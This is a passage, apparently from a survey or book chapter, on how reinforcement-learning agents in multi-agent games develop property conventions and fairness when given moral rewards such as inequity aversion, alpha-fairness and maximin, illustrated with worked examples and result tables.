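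In the simulations, two agents played repeatedly and received their roles at random on each trial. Each agent kept four values, for producing, not producing, taking and leaving. After a trial, it moved the value of its latest action a tenth of the way towards the reward it had received. It chose between actions with a *softmax* rule, which favours the action with the higher value but sometimes picks the other. At the setting used in the simulations, an agent whose two values differ by 1 picks the higher-valued action about 73% of the time.

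Shiravand and André varied two things. A *selfish* agent learned from its own payoff, while a *utilitarian* agent learned from the sum of both payoffs. A *non-temporal* agent updated only the action it had just taken. A *temporal* agent, after a trial as scrounger, also updated its earlier choices to take or leave, within a limited window of past trials. It moved the value of a choice made $j$ trials ago towards the current reward $r_t$ multiplied by $\gamma^j$:

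$$Q(\text{past choice}) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(\text{past choice}) + \alpha\,\gamma^{j} r_t$$

In 20,000 simulations, the unproductive outcome dominated with either kind of learning when both players were selfish. When both were utilitarian, the producer produced and the scrounger took. The same happened when only the producer was utilitarian, since it would work for the scrounger's benefit.

When a selfish producer met a utilitarian scrounger, temporal learning changed the dominant outcome from the unproductive one to private property, in which the producer produced and the scrounger left the resource alone.

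The payoffs in the table suggest why. When a utilitarian scrounger takes the resource, the total payoff is 5, but the producer earns nothing and becomes less willing to produce. Suppose, to simplify, that the producer stops for the next three trials after losing the resource but keeps producing if the scrounger leaves it. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a temporal learner updates the value of taking towards 5, and then towards 1.8, 1.62 and 1.46 over the three trials without production, an average of about 2.5. It updates the value of leaving towards 3, 2.7, 2.43 and 2.19, an average of about 2.6, so leaving is slightly better. A non-temporal learner would compare only 5 with 3, so it would take the resource.

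Temporal learning does not help a selfish scrounger, because the scrounger earns 1 both when it leaves the resource alone and when the producer makes nothing. Its restraint keeps the producer working, but it gains nothing from this as a scrounger, whereas taking the resource occasionally earns it 5.

The ordinary Q-learning update would not have had the same effect on these agents. It adds the discounted value of the next state, but the only state in this game is the agent's role. The program draws that role at random, so its estimated value is the same whether the agent has just taken something or left it. To learn that taking discourages production, the agent needs either a state that records how the producer has been behaving or an update that uses the rewards that actually followed.

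### Whether credit for restraint is a moral rule

Shiravand and André call the private-property outcome seemingly deontological, meaning that the scrounger appears to follow a duty regardless of consequences. It leaves the resource alone even though taking it would benefit both the scrounger and the pair within a single trial. But over several trials, restraint can produce the higher total because it keeps the producer working, and the temporal learner's values reflect this.

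If a producer kept producing however much it lost, later rewards would be the same whether the scrounger took the resource or left it. The scrounger would then learn to take, because taking gives the larger immediate total. An agent with a moral constraint against taking would still refrain. The temporal learner's restraint is a form of prudence, although the learner protects the total payoff and not just its own.

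The designer's moral choices still matter here. A temporal learner passes credit back only to its choices between taking and leaving, so the designer has singled out the decisions that bear on property. Shiravand and André motivate the method in terms that resemble reciprocity, saying that an agent whose opponent treats it morally would give a bonus to the earlier actions that led to that treatment. But the agent gives the bonus to whatever it did earlier, including taking, so the update favours restraint only if better rewards tend to follow restraint.

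The scrounger's reward is the larger moral ingredient. It is the sum of both payoffs, so it makes the agent count a loss to someone else as a loss. The private-property result shows that a reward with no property term can produce respect for possession, if the learner can trace the later effects of taking. Because the reward is already a moral one, the result doesn't show that task reward alone can do the same.

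A second study by Shiravand and André comes closer to doing without a moral reward. Its agents were selfish, but some of them learned the values of whole strategies instead of single actions. A strategy specifies what to do in both roles, such as "produce as producer, leave as scrounger". The agent chooses a strategy, plays the part that fits its current role, and then updates the strategy that matches what the two agents actually did. For example, if a producer chose "produce and leave" but the other agent took the resource, the producer updates "produce and take".

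Because each agent plays both roles, the value of "produce and take" is the average of what it earns when it takes and when it loses. With the payoffs in the table, that average is 2.5, compared with 1.5 for "produce and leave" and 1 for producing nothing. Selfish strategy learners settled on "produce and take", the utilitarian outcome. Shiravand and André then changed the scrounger's payoff so that private property gave the highest total. For example, if taking earned the scrounger 2.5 instead of 5, "produce and take" would average 1.25 and "produce and leave" would still average 1.5. With the changed payoff, the strategy learners settled on private property. Ordinary selfish learners remained unproductive in both versions.

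No agent in this study counted another's payoff. But the update rule makes an agent judge taking as a practice that applies to both agents, so it cannot count what it gains as a scrounger without also counting what it loses as a producer. This is close to the golden rule, which Shiravand and André discuss as a basis for morality, but the designer has built it into the learning procedure instead of the reward. It falls short of a norm of ownership, because the agents have learned only to avoid waste and still take freely when taking raises the total.

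### Thieves that learn and victims that do not

The victims in these games could stop producing but could not retaliate. Retaliation gives a selfish thief a more direct reason for restraint, provided the victim keeps retaliating, and a learning victim may not. Suppose the thief gains 2 from a theft and the victim loses 2, and that if the victim punishes the thief, the victim loses another 1 and the thief loses 4. If the victim keeps punishing, each theft leaves the thief with −2, and the thief learns to stop. But the victim ends up with −3 if it punishes and −2 if it does nothing, so a victim that learns from immediate rewards will stop punishing, and the thief will then learn to steal.

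*Flexible theft and resolute punishment* (MacGlashan, Littman and Cushman, 2014) applies natural selection to this problem. Its agents used Q-learning and reproduced in proportion to the objective rewards they collected, but each learned from its own subjective reward function, which could evolve to differ from the objective one. An agent might, for example, find punishing thieves rewarding in itself. With the invented numbers above, a subjective bonus of 1.5 would make punishing worth −1.5 to the victim, compared with −2 for doing nothing, so the victim would never learn to stop punishing.

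Agents typically evolved a bias towards punishing thieves that was too strong for learning to overcome. They also evolved a weak bias against stealing, which they could quickly unlearn when a victim did not punish. MacGlashan and colleagues found a qualitatively similar pattern in human participants, who were flexible about stealing but persistent in punishing it.

Morris, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution of Flexibility and Rigidity in Retaliatory Punishment*, developed the explanation through evolutionary analysis, further simulations and behavioural experiments. Both thief and victim face a trade-off. A flexible player can treat opponents differently, which is useful when only some victims punish, but in a competitive game flexibility can also lead to systematically worse behaviour. How evolution resolves the trade-off depends on the dynamics of learning. In the example above,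 punishing harms the victim immediately and benefits it only after the thief has changed its behaviour, so a victim that can learn is likely to stop punishing too soon.

No designer gave these agents a moral term, but selection added something similar to their subjective rewards. It was mostly a taste for retaliation among victims. The thieves had only a mild reluctance to steal, so they left punishers alone and stole from everyone else. That falls well short of a norm of ownership, which would also protect owners who cannot defend themselves.

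Retaliation eases the second-order free-rider problem that Flentge and colleagues found, because a victim that punishes the agent that stole from it gets at least part of the benefit.

### Territories and trades in richer worlds

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), Perolat, Leibo and colleagues trained selfish deep Q-learners, whose value estimates come from a neural network, in a simulated orchard. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, but if agents strip an area bare, nothing grows there until the next episode. Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent from the game for 25 steps. The beam doesn't directly change either agent's reward, but the target misses the chance to gather apples and the shooter spends time aiming.

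For about the first 900 episodes, the agents gathered apples so inefficiently that they left plenty to grow back. They then became good enough at harvesting to destroy the stock, and at the worst point collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. The harvest began to recover after about 1500 episodes, when agents discovered they could use the beam to remove competitors. With fewer agents harvesting at any moment, the trees survived, and the total harvest eventually rose slightly above its original level, although no agent had learned restraint for the sake of the others. Agents trained without the beam harvested much less sustainably.

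Something like property appeared when Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of twelve agents. That agent learned to keep the others out of one part of the map, harvested it sustainably and collected more apples than they did, while the others generally exhausted the rest. Under Hume's convention, each person leaves others' goods alone in return for the same treatment, whereas this agent kept its territory by force against others who could not shoot back.

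When every agent had the beam, the shape of the map mattered. Perolat and colleagues measured equality as

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i<j} |R_i - R_j|}{N\,(R_1 + \dots + R_N)}$$

where $R_i$ is the total reward of agent $i$, $N$ is the number of agents, and the sum on top counts each pair of agents once. $E$ is 1 if all agents collect the same amount, and with twelve agents it falls to 1/12 if one of them collects everything. Walls that made an area easier to defend led to more inequality. The first agent to learn how to keep others out could take most of the rewards for a long time, and on one map with an especially rich region the others never caught up. Exclusive possession protected the trees, but it did nothing to share out the apples, much as the finder-keeper rule did nothing to even out inheritances.

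The agents also used the beam more than was best for the group. Late in training, an agent that used it earned more than one that did not, whatever the others did, so the equilibrium was for everyone to use it. The average return would have been highest if seven agents had not used it.

Agents can also secure possessions without force. In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Garbus and Pollack, 2023), four agents gather fruit on one side of a map and greens on the other. An agent earns a reward of 0.1 per step if it eats only one kind of food and 1 if it eats both. It can drop food and pick it up, but it cannot attack other agents or take food they are carrying. At night, agents lose up to 10 units of reward per step unless they stay near a campfire, so they spend long periods together and rarely have time to gather both foods.

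After about 55,000 training iterations, the agents began to trade. In four of the five main runs, they formed pairs that all traded the same way. The partners stood a cell apart, each dropped half a unit of food, and then they swapped places and picked up what the other had left. The distance gave each time to recover its food if the other tried to cheat. To test this, Garbus and Pollack took control of agents and made them grab food without giving any in return or take back their own offer, and the partner withdrew its food every time.

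Garbus and Pollack had more success making an outsider steal from a trading pair, which they managed with seven of eight pairs. Some pairs refused to trade near an outsider or stopped after a theft, while others ignored the thief. When the researchers kept an agent's usual partner away from the fire, some agents traded almost as much with a new partner, but many did not trade at all.

In the fifth run, one agent dropped some of its greens away from where it meant to trade. This drew a second agent away, leaving the first free to trade with a third. When Garbus and Pollack stopped the first agent from leaving the food, the second interfered with the trade and took what it could. They compare leaving the food to *tolerated theft*, an anthropological explanation of food sharing in which those with plenty let others take some because it isn't worth defending.

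All of these agents took food whenever they could do so safely. The program prevented them from taking food out of another agent's hands, and food on the ground went to whichever agent reached it first. The agents learned to arrange their trades so that a partner had little opportunity to steal, and they gave something up to a troublesome agent when that left them better off. The tests with outsiders suggest that the agents did not respect one another's property, although their peaceful trading alone could give that impression.

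Trading also depended heavily on the environment. When Garbus and Pollack reduced the maximum night penalty from 10 to 3, agents stayed out longer to gather both foods themselves and traded less. With no penalty, they occasionally dropped food they did not need, but others rarely gave anything in return. Garbus and Pollack compare the long nights at the campfire to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the same agents meet often enough to benefit from cooperating.

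### A convention that the learners did not find

People can also establish property without outside enforcement, but they do it partly by talking and reasoning. Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson (2010), in *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property*, had participants run a small laboratory economy in which they could specialise, trade, and steal from one another at no cost. Property emerged in some groups, when participants organised themselves, saw what they could gain from trade, persuaded others that everyone would benefit from avoiding theft, and backed this up with their own conduct. Giving participants private means of protection made outcomes worse on average. Kimbrough and colleagues agree with Hume that property is a convention.

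Kimbrough (2010), in *Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade*, asked whether simple software agents would do the same. His agents learned by hill climbing, trying changes in behaviour and keeping those that improved results. They also had a built-in tendency to reciprocate, so they were not pure reward learners. He set their parameters to reproduce human behaviour in an economy with secure property, then used the agents to predict what people would do when anyone could take anything.

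The prediction failed because the participants invented a way to trade that the agents could not use. In five of six sessions, people traded by taking goods from each other, a convention Kimbrough calls *mutual taking*, and this crowded out theft. When Kimbrough made the convention available to the software agents, they adopted it and again behaved like the human participants.

The agents therefore had enough incentive to keep the convention but could not come up with it themselves. Garbus and Pollack's agents worked out how to trade using basic movements, but only after tens of thousands of training iterations and up to four days of computing. A designer can shorten the search by offering a promising convention as an option, as Kimbrough did, and letting the agents learn whether it increases their reward. Penalising every act of taking would have worked poorly as a substitute in his economy,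 because mutual taking and theft involve the same physical act.

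## Fairness as a term in the reward

A selfish learner leaves other agents' things alone only when taking them would lower its own reward. To get fair conduct in other situations, a designer can add a moral reward that depends on how much each agent gets. Much of the work on such rewards goes back to a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. The formula helps explain why people in laboratory games often share money they could keep.

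### Two kinds of inequity aversion

*Inequity aversion* is a dislike of unequal shares. If $N$ agents receive payoffs $r_1, \dots, r_N$, Fehr and Schmidt give agent $i$ the utility

$$U_i = r_i - \alpha_i B_i - \beta_i A_i$$

$B_i$ is the total amount by which the agent is behind those who have more, divided by $N-1$, the number of other agents. $A_i$ is the total amount by which it is ahead of those who have less, also divided by $N-1$. So $\alpha_i$ sets the agent's aversion to *disadvantageous* inequity and $\beta_i$ its aversion to *advantageous* inequity. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) extends the formula to Markov games and loosely compares the two aversions to envy and guilt.

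Suppose three agents get 12, 2 and 1, with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the values that gave Hughes and colleagues their strongest results. The richest agent is 10 ahead of one agent and 11 ahead of the other, so its reward falls by $0.05 \times 21/2$, or about 0.5. The poorest is 11 behind one and 1 behind the other, so its reward falls by $5 \times 12/2 = 30$, to −29. If each agent got 4, there would be no penalty.

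The formula assumes that all payoffs arrive together. In a Markov game they don't, and an agent that compared rewards step by step would pay a guilt penalty for eating an apple a moment before its neighbour ate one. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals that fade over time:

$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\lambda$ sets how fast old rewards fade. The totals $e$ replace the payoffs in the two penalty terms, and the agent's own task reward is unchanged. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.9$, an apple eaten ten steps ago still counts for about 0.32 of its original reward.

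Because of this smoothing, small coefficients matter more than they seem to. An agent that eats one apple while the others have nothing incurs a penalty of $\beta$ on that step, $0.891\beta$ on the next, and so on, for a total of about $9.2\beta$. At $\beta = 0.05$, the total is 0.46, nearly half the value of the apple.

### Guilt in one game, envy in the other

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents in two games. In both, an apple gives a reward of 1, and an agent can fine another, which reduces its own reward by 1 and the target's by 50.

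In *Cleanup*, apples grow in a field only if a river some distance away is clean enough. Waste keeps accumulating in the river, and each episode starts with too much of it for any apples to grow. Some agent has to leave the field to clean the river, which earns no reward, while those who stay eat the resulting apples. *Harvest*, which resembles the orchard of Perolat and colleagues, requires agents to leave some apples uneaten so that more can grow. An apple's chance of growing back in any step is 5% if at least three others remain nearby, 0.5% if only one does, and zero if none do.

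Selfish learners did badly in both games. Guilt helped most in Cleanup, where two agents in groups of five guilty agents learned to clean large amounts of waste consistently. An agent that is ahead can reduce its guilt penalty fastest by cleaning, because cleaning makes more apples grow for the others. Envy did not help in Cleanup, because fining a free rider does not in itself make cleaning more attractive.

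In Harvest, by contrast, guilt brought only a small improvement even when all five agents had it, whereas a single envious agent made the harvest sustainable by fining agents that took too much. An envious agent that is ten apples behind one other agent loses $5 \times 10/4 = 12.5$ reward on every step, so it benefits from giving up 1 reward to reduce that agent's by 50. The others then learn from the fines to leave apples on the trees.

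Timing explains much of the benefit. The damage from overharvesting or neglecting the river comes long after the act, so a reinforcement learner struggles to connect the two, whereas inequity appears almost immediately. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the moral reward, the benefit disappeared, which suggests that the reward helps by giving agents an early signal of harm as well as by changing their objective.

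Guilt worked only when it was common in the group, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that guilty agents are quite exploitable. When a guilty agent gets ahead, its reward pushes it to help the others, but nothing pushes selfish agents to help in return. The rule-followers without memory in the finder-keeper simulations had the same problem. Envious agents are harder to exploit because they fight back, but in Harvest the fines destroyed a large part of what the group gained.

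Envious agents can also destroy value without benefiting the group. In a smaller experiment, two agents sat in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer agent could press a button that removed all the apples its neighbour had not yet collected. Selfish agents left the button alone because it gained them nothing, but envious agents pressed it because doing so raised their utility under the formula. In the example with payoffs of 12, 2 and 1, the poorest agent's utility would rise from −29 to 1 if the others' payoffs fell to 1, even though its own payoff would not change. In similar tests, guilty agents gave apples away, even when the apples came from their own supply.

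### Scoring the whole division

A designer can give all agents one shared objective that scores the whole set of returns, instead of giving each agent its own envy and guilt. The simplest is the *sum of returns*, or utilitarian objective. *Maximin*, which comes from the philosopher John Rawls, maximises the lowest return. *Proportional fairness*, which engineers first used to share out capacity in communication networks, maximises the sum of the logarithms of the returns. This is equivalent to maximising their product, which economists call Nash welfare.

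All three belong to one family. *Alpha-fairness* replaces each return $x$ with

$$U_\alpha(x) = \frac{x^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} \quad (\alpha \neq 1), \qquad U_1(x) = \ln x$$

and adds up the results. This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the envy coefficient. At $\alpha = 0$ the objective is the plain sum and at $\alpha = 1$ it is proportional fairness. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, it approaches maximin. The table compares two ways of dividing returns among three agents.

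| Objective | $\alpha$ | Score of (12, 2, 1) | Score of (4, 4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | **15** | 12 |
| Intermediate | 0.5 | 11.8 | **12** |
| Proportional fairness (as a product) | 1 | 24 | **64** |
| Maximin | ∞ | 1 | **4** |

The unequal division has the higher total by 3 units. The ranking reverses at an $\alpha$ of about 0.43, so even a mild concern for the worse off is enough to reject the unequal division.

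Proportional fairness and maximin agree here, but not once agents can mix the two outcomes. Suppose they produce (12, 2, 1) in one episode out of five and (4, 4, 4) in the rest. Their expected returns are then 5.6, 3.6 and 3.4. The product rises from 64 to about 68.5, so proportional fairness ranks the mixture higher, and the sum is higher too. Maximin ranks it lower because the lowest return falls from 4 to 3.4. Under maximin, no gain to the better-off agents, however large, can make up for a drop in the lowest return.

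These objectives also handle the destruction of value better than envy does. If the two richer agents in (12, 2, 1) lost everything above 1, the sum would fall from 15 to 3 and the product from 24 to 1. The minimum would stay at 1, so maximin gives agents no reason either to destroy a neighbour's surplus or to spare it. The change would count as an improvement only under a measure of equality alone.

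### Learning to maximise a fair objective

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined concern for another agent's return with concern for equality. For two agents with returns $R_{\text{self}}$ and $R_{\text{other}}$, the utility is

$$u = \big(s\,R_{\text{self}}^{\,\rho} + (1-s)\,R_{\text{other}}^{\,\rho}\big)^{1/\rho}$$

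where $s$ is the weight on the agent's own return. This is a weighted relative of alpha-fairness, with $\rho$ in the role of $1-\alpha$. At $\rho = 1$ it is a weighted sum, and as $\rho$ falls it moves through a weighted product towards the minimum. Because the formula uses returns, it concerns what the agents will get from now on, whereas Hughes and colleagues' running totals concern what they already have.

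Wei and colleagues tested it on pairs of agents in a harder version of Cleanup, in which the cleaning beam failed half the time. They used $s = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.2$ and trained each kind of agent ten times. The equality measure runs from 0, when one agent gets everything, to 1.

| What each agent maximises | Total reward per step | Equality of rewards | Runs in which both agents cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
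| Its own reward | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0 of 10 |
| The pair's total reward | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0 of 10 |
| Its reward minus envy and guilt penalties | 0.14 | 0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| The combined utility | 0.31 | 0.77 | 9 of 10 |

Agents that maximised the total reward settled into a division of labour in which one cleaned and the other ate nearly all the apples. The total does not depend on who eats, so the objective did not penalise this inequality. The division was also inefficient, because pairs that shared the cleaning collected far more.

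The Harvest results show that agents can score high on equality while collecting less. Selfish agents had the most equal rewards, with a score of 0.99, because they stripped the orchard together. They collected 0.49 per step, compared with 0.72 for agents with the combined utility, whose equality score was 0.96. Wei and colleagues trained every method in that comparison with a single random seed, so the exact figures deserve less weight than those from Cleanup.

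Proportional fairness also did better than the sum of returns in a larger group. In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) trained groups of seven agents in Cleanup to maximise either the sum of their returns or the sum of their log returns, which is the proportionally fair objective. By the end of training, groups with the fair objective ate about 120 apples per episode, while those with the plain sum ate only about 40. Under the plain sum, two agents did all the harvesting, and the Gini coefficient, which is 0 for equal shares and close to 1 when one agent has nearly everything, was near 0.8.

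Agents trained to maximise the total ended up with a third of it because they failed to find a better policy. The objective did not steer them away from one, since a policy that yields 120 apples also scores higher on the sum. When an agent's reward includes everyone else's apples, most of that reward is unrelated to what the agent just did, and it can score well while doing nothing useful. Hughes and colleagues had already given this weakness, often called the lazy agent problem, as a reason not to train on the group's total. The fair objective divides each agent's contribution to the learning signal by that agent's expected return, so agents that are already doing well dominate the signal less.

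Xu and colleagues also worked out how much concern for others it takes to stabilise cooperation. Let an agent maximise the log of its own payoff plus $a$ times the log of the other's. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with $R$ for mutual cooperation, $T$ for defecting against a cooperator and $S$ for cooperating with a defector, cooperation is an equilibrium when

$$a \ge \frac{\ln T - \ln R}{\ln R - \ln S}$$

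With the payoffs from the game of the two food stores ($T = 4$, $R = 3$, $S = 1$), the threshold is about 0.26. Without logarithms it would be $(4-3)/(3-1) = 0.5$. The logarithm lowers it because a raid takes the victim from 3 to 1, a much larger proportional change than the raider's gain from 3 to 4. But mutual defection remains an equilibrium. At $a = 0.3$, if one agent switches to cooperation while the other defects, its utility drops from 0.90 to 0.42. This reward therefore makes cooperation stable once the agents reach it, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

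Groups with altruism $a = 0.7$ ate the most apples, and groups with $a = 1$, where all agents share the same objective, ate the fewest. Groups with $a = 0.2$ also ate fewer than those with $a = 0.7$, because their agents were less inclined to coordinate on cleaning. Episodes lasted only 100 steps, and Xu and colleagues point out that seven agents put little pressure on the apple supply in this setup. It is still unclear how proportional fairness would fare under real scarcity.

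The learning method in that work had no guarantee of improving the fair objective. *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026) provides one for the whole alpha-fair family. Its agents update their policies one at a time in random order, each taking the earlier updates into account, and each is penalised for straying far from its old policy. The paper proves that the fair objective never falls and that the policies approach a Nash equilibrium, although several agents changing together might still improve the objective. The practical algorithms only approximate the procedure in the proof.

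In this method, each agent's advantage (how much better an action is for that agent than its average action) gets a weight of roughly $1/V^\alpha$, where $V$ is the agent's expected return. At $\alpha = 1$, an agent with a return of 12 has 1/12 the weight of an agent with a return of 1. At $\alpha = 2$, it has 1/144. Training then depends almost entirely on the weakest learner, and if that agent gets stuck, the others do too. Xu and colleagues found that performance degraded above $\alpha = 1$.

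They tried $\alpha$ values of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. In Harvest, the fair algorithms seemed to gather slightly more apples than versions trained on the sum, with lower Gini coefficients. Higher values of $\alpha$ mostly gave more equal results. In Cleanup, the gain in apples was minimal, and the group's earlier algorithm for proportional fairness, which had no guarantees, seemed to do better than the new ones.

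### Maximin and agents with unequal plots

In all these games the agents had equal abilities and equal access to the apples. In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) gave agents unequal opportunities and a reward based on maximin. In one of their two scenarios, four agents gather berries from garden allotments. Each agent can harvest only its own allotment, and some allotments grow more than others. An agent can eat a berry, keep it or throw it to another agent. Its well-being is how long it could survive on its health and the berries it carries.

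The method, RAWL·E, adds 0.4 to an agent's reward when its action improves the well-being of the worst-off agent. It subtracts 0.4 when the agent could have done this but chose another action. Woodgate and colleagues call these amounts self-directed sanctions, but they are a moral reward in the sense used here because no other agent imposes them.

The size of the rewards explains most of what the agents learned. An ordinary agent in this study earns 1 for eating a berry and 0.5 for throwing one, so it has an immediate reason to eat. A RAWL·E agent earns 0.8 for eating, or 0.4 if it passes up a chance to help the worst off, and 0.9 for a throw that does help. Woodgate and colleagues lowered the reward for eating from 1 to 0.8 to keep RAWL·E agents from simply collecting more reward. That change alone makes throwing relatively more attractive, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the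 effect of the fairness term.

Over 2000 test episodes of up to 50 steps in the allotments, the averages were as follows.

| Measure | Ordinary agents | RAWL·E agents |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of well-being | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Gini coefficient of berries eaten | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Well-being of the worst-off agent | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Berries eaten by the agent that ate least | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
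| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 |
| Length of episode | 47.36 | 48.19 |

The worst-off agent gained a lot, without a loss to the group as a whole. The differences in berries eaten, both by the agent that ate least and by the group, were not statistically significant, and the difference in episode length was negligible. The results were similar but weaker in the other scenario, where tall agents could see only berries in trees and short agents only those on the ground.

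Woodgate and colleagues also recorded the rules that agents' behaviour followed, and counted a rule as a norm once 90% of the agents followed it. A typical norm was to throw a berry when the agent was in good health, had some berries and had a neighbour who was doing badly. This is probably not a norm in the stricter sense, because the agents threw berries to increase their reward, and nothing in the design made them expect it of one another or object when another agent ate instead.

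### What counts as equal when agents differ

Inequity aversion works poorly when agents have unequal opportunities. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, trained ten agents in Harvest, where an agent could temporarily remove others with a beam. Five agents earned 1.5 per apple and the other five only 0.5. A low earner fell behind even if it gathered as many apples as anyone else, and the envy term then reduced its reward further. The low earners stopped moving and left the apples to the high earners.

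A related method, *social value orientation*, failed in a different way. In the version Demir and colleagues used, it penalises an agent when its recent rewards differ from the average of the others'. High and low earners fired the beam about equally often, but the high earners were out of the game more, so the low earners must have been aiming at them. Removing a high earner narrows the gap in rewards and so reduces the penalty, whether or not the high earner has done anything wrong.

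Demir and colleagues made three changes. The main one was to compare each agent with its own record before comparing it with others:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{current total} - \text{lowest total}}{\text{highest total} - \text{lowest total}}$$

All three are values of the agent's own running total, and the lowest and highest are the extremes it has reached so far. Demir and colleagues illustrate the idea with two prisoners, the second of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If both cooperate, the first serves 1 year and the second serves 6. The second prisoner's raw outcome is much worse, but on the new scale both score 0.67, two thirds of the way from their worst outcome to their best.

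The second change was to let the designer give agents different weights for the moral reward, so that those with more influence over the environment have a stronger duty to the group. In Harvest, high earners had a weight of 6 and low earners 4. With the modified inequity aversion, both types cooperated, and they used the beam less. The modified social value orientation closed the gap in how often the two types were out of the game. In a second game, Coins, the modified agents were also quicker to learn to cooperate. Demir and colleagues tested all the changes together, so the experiments don't show how much each contributed.

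Rescaling solves the problem of misplaced envy, but it does not correct for the agents' unequal prospects. Suppose one agent has had between 0 and 2 and now has 2, while another has had between 0 and 12 and now has 6. The first scores 1 and the second 0.5, so the formula counts the poorer agent as ahead and penalises it for guilt. In RAWL·E, by contrast, agents with rich allotments throw berries to those with poor ones. The two designs differ on whether fairness should make up for bad luck in what an agent can do or earn, and the designer has to choose between them because no experiment can settle that question.

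Proportional fairness lies in between. If one agent's rewards all doubled, every product would double too, and the ranking of divisions would stay the same. For instance, (12, 2, 1) and (4, 4, 4) would become (24, 2, 1) and (8, 4, 4), with products of 48 and 128 instead of 24 and 64. An agent that earns more reward per apple therefore gets neither a larger nor a smaller share of the apples because of it.

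Demir and colleagues' third change limits what agents know about each other's rewards. Hughes and colleagues let every agent see everyone's running total at every step, RAWL·E agents see everyone's well-being, and the alpha-fair method assumes that agents can see the full state of the game. Outside a simulation, an agent often won't know how much reward others are getting. In the modified version, an agent sees the running totals only of agents within its field of view. For every other agent, it copies the most recent estimate held by an agent it can see.

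That removes the need for a central record, but agents must still report their totals honestly. An agent that understated its total would look poor to its neighbours, so guilty neighbours would work for it and envious ones would leave it alone. None of these experiments let agents misreport their totals.

### Measuring guilt instead of choosing it

Every method so far needs weights for the moral reward, and designers mostly find them by trying several and keeping the ones that work. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to estimate a weight from human data instead. They used an existing brain-imaging study in which 40 participants chose between a sure payment and a lottery, sometimes only for themselves and sometimes for a partner too, and regularly rated their happiness. Using only the choices and ratings, Mehta and Shah estimated how much worse participants felt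 about a partner's bad result when they had made the choice themselves than when the partner had, and got a value of 1.118.

They then trained two agents that took turns choosing for both. If the chooser picked the lottery and its partner got less than the lottery's average payout, the chooser lost $w$ times the shortfall. Four versions differed only in $w$.

| Guilt weight $w$ | Share of safe choices | Total reward | Gap between the two agents' returns |
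|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.101 | 22.7 | 2.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.150 | 20.4 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 0.398 | 20.1 | 1.78 |
| 1.118, from human data | 0.459 | 18.4 | 1.55 |

People choosing for themselves and a partner had taken the safe option 48.4% of the time, and the agents whose weight was estimated from human data came closest to that rate. But the match is weak evidence that the weight was right. The weight's standard error was 7.39, so the data are compatible with anything from about −13 to 16, including no guilt at all. Safe choices became more common as the weight rose, so a designer who had guessed a number slightly above 1 would probably have done just as well. Agents could also match the average human rate while choosing the safe option on quite different lotteries than people did. Mehta and Shah trained each version with one random seed, and they treat the estimate as a starting assumption rather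 than an established effect.

The form of the penalty may prove more useful than its numerical value. The penalty applies only when the agent's own choice led to the partner's loss, not when the partner brought an equally bad result on itself.

### Who found the apples

Unlike norms of ownership, the other fairness terms depend only on how much each agent ends up with or is about to get, not on how the agent acquires it.

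A term that compares only rewards cannot account for which agent did the work to earn them. In Wei and colleagues' version of Cleanup, the inequity-averse pairs had fairly equal rewards, with a score of 0.60. On the same kind of scale, their shares of the cleaning scored only 0.22, where 0 means that one agent did all of it. The free rider had learned to leave some of the apples to the agent that cleaned, but not to clean. Pairs with the combined utility scored 0.74 for cleaning, although their reward did not include labour either.

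A second gap is that these fairness terms can favour taking what another agent owns. In Coins, a red and a blue agent collect coins, and each owns those of its own colour. Either agent earns 1 for any coin it picks up, but in the standard game the owner loses 2 when the other agent takes one of its coins. Without that penalty, suppose red collects six red coins and blue collects two blue ones. If blue then takes two of red's coins, the returns change from 6 and 2 to 4 and 4. The theft counts as an improvement under proportional fairness, because the product of returns rises from 12 to 16, and under maximin, because the minimum rises from 2 to 4. It also counts as an improvement under inequity aversion, because the envy and guilt terms fall to zero. The sum of returns stays at 8, so maximising it does not discourage the theft either.

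With the penalty restored, the same theft leaves red with 0 and blue with 4, and the sum, the product and the minimum all fall. Demir and colleagues' agents learned to collect mostly their own coins, as if they respected ownership, but the fairness term discouraged taking only because the game already penalised it. Where the owner loses no more than the taker gains, an agent trained to be fair has a reason to take from anyone who has more. To protect what a rich agent has found or made, the designer has to penalise taking itself.

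## Duty, kindness and equality as rewards

A moral reward can depend on what an agent does, not only on how much each agent gets. Tennant and colleagues compared both kinds of reward by training pairs of agents in three simple games. Their moral agents learned from the moral reward alone, so an agent's own payoff affected its learning only if the moral reward included it.

### Five moral rewards

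Let $r_i$ be an agent's task reward in the current round and $r_j$ the other agent's. The five moral rewards are as follows.

- The *utilitarian* reward is the total payoff, $r_i + r_j$.
- The *deontological* or duty reward is $-\xi$ if the agent defects after the other cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise.
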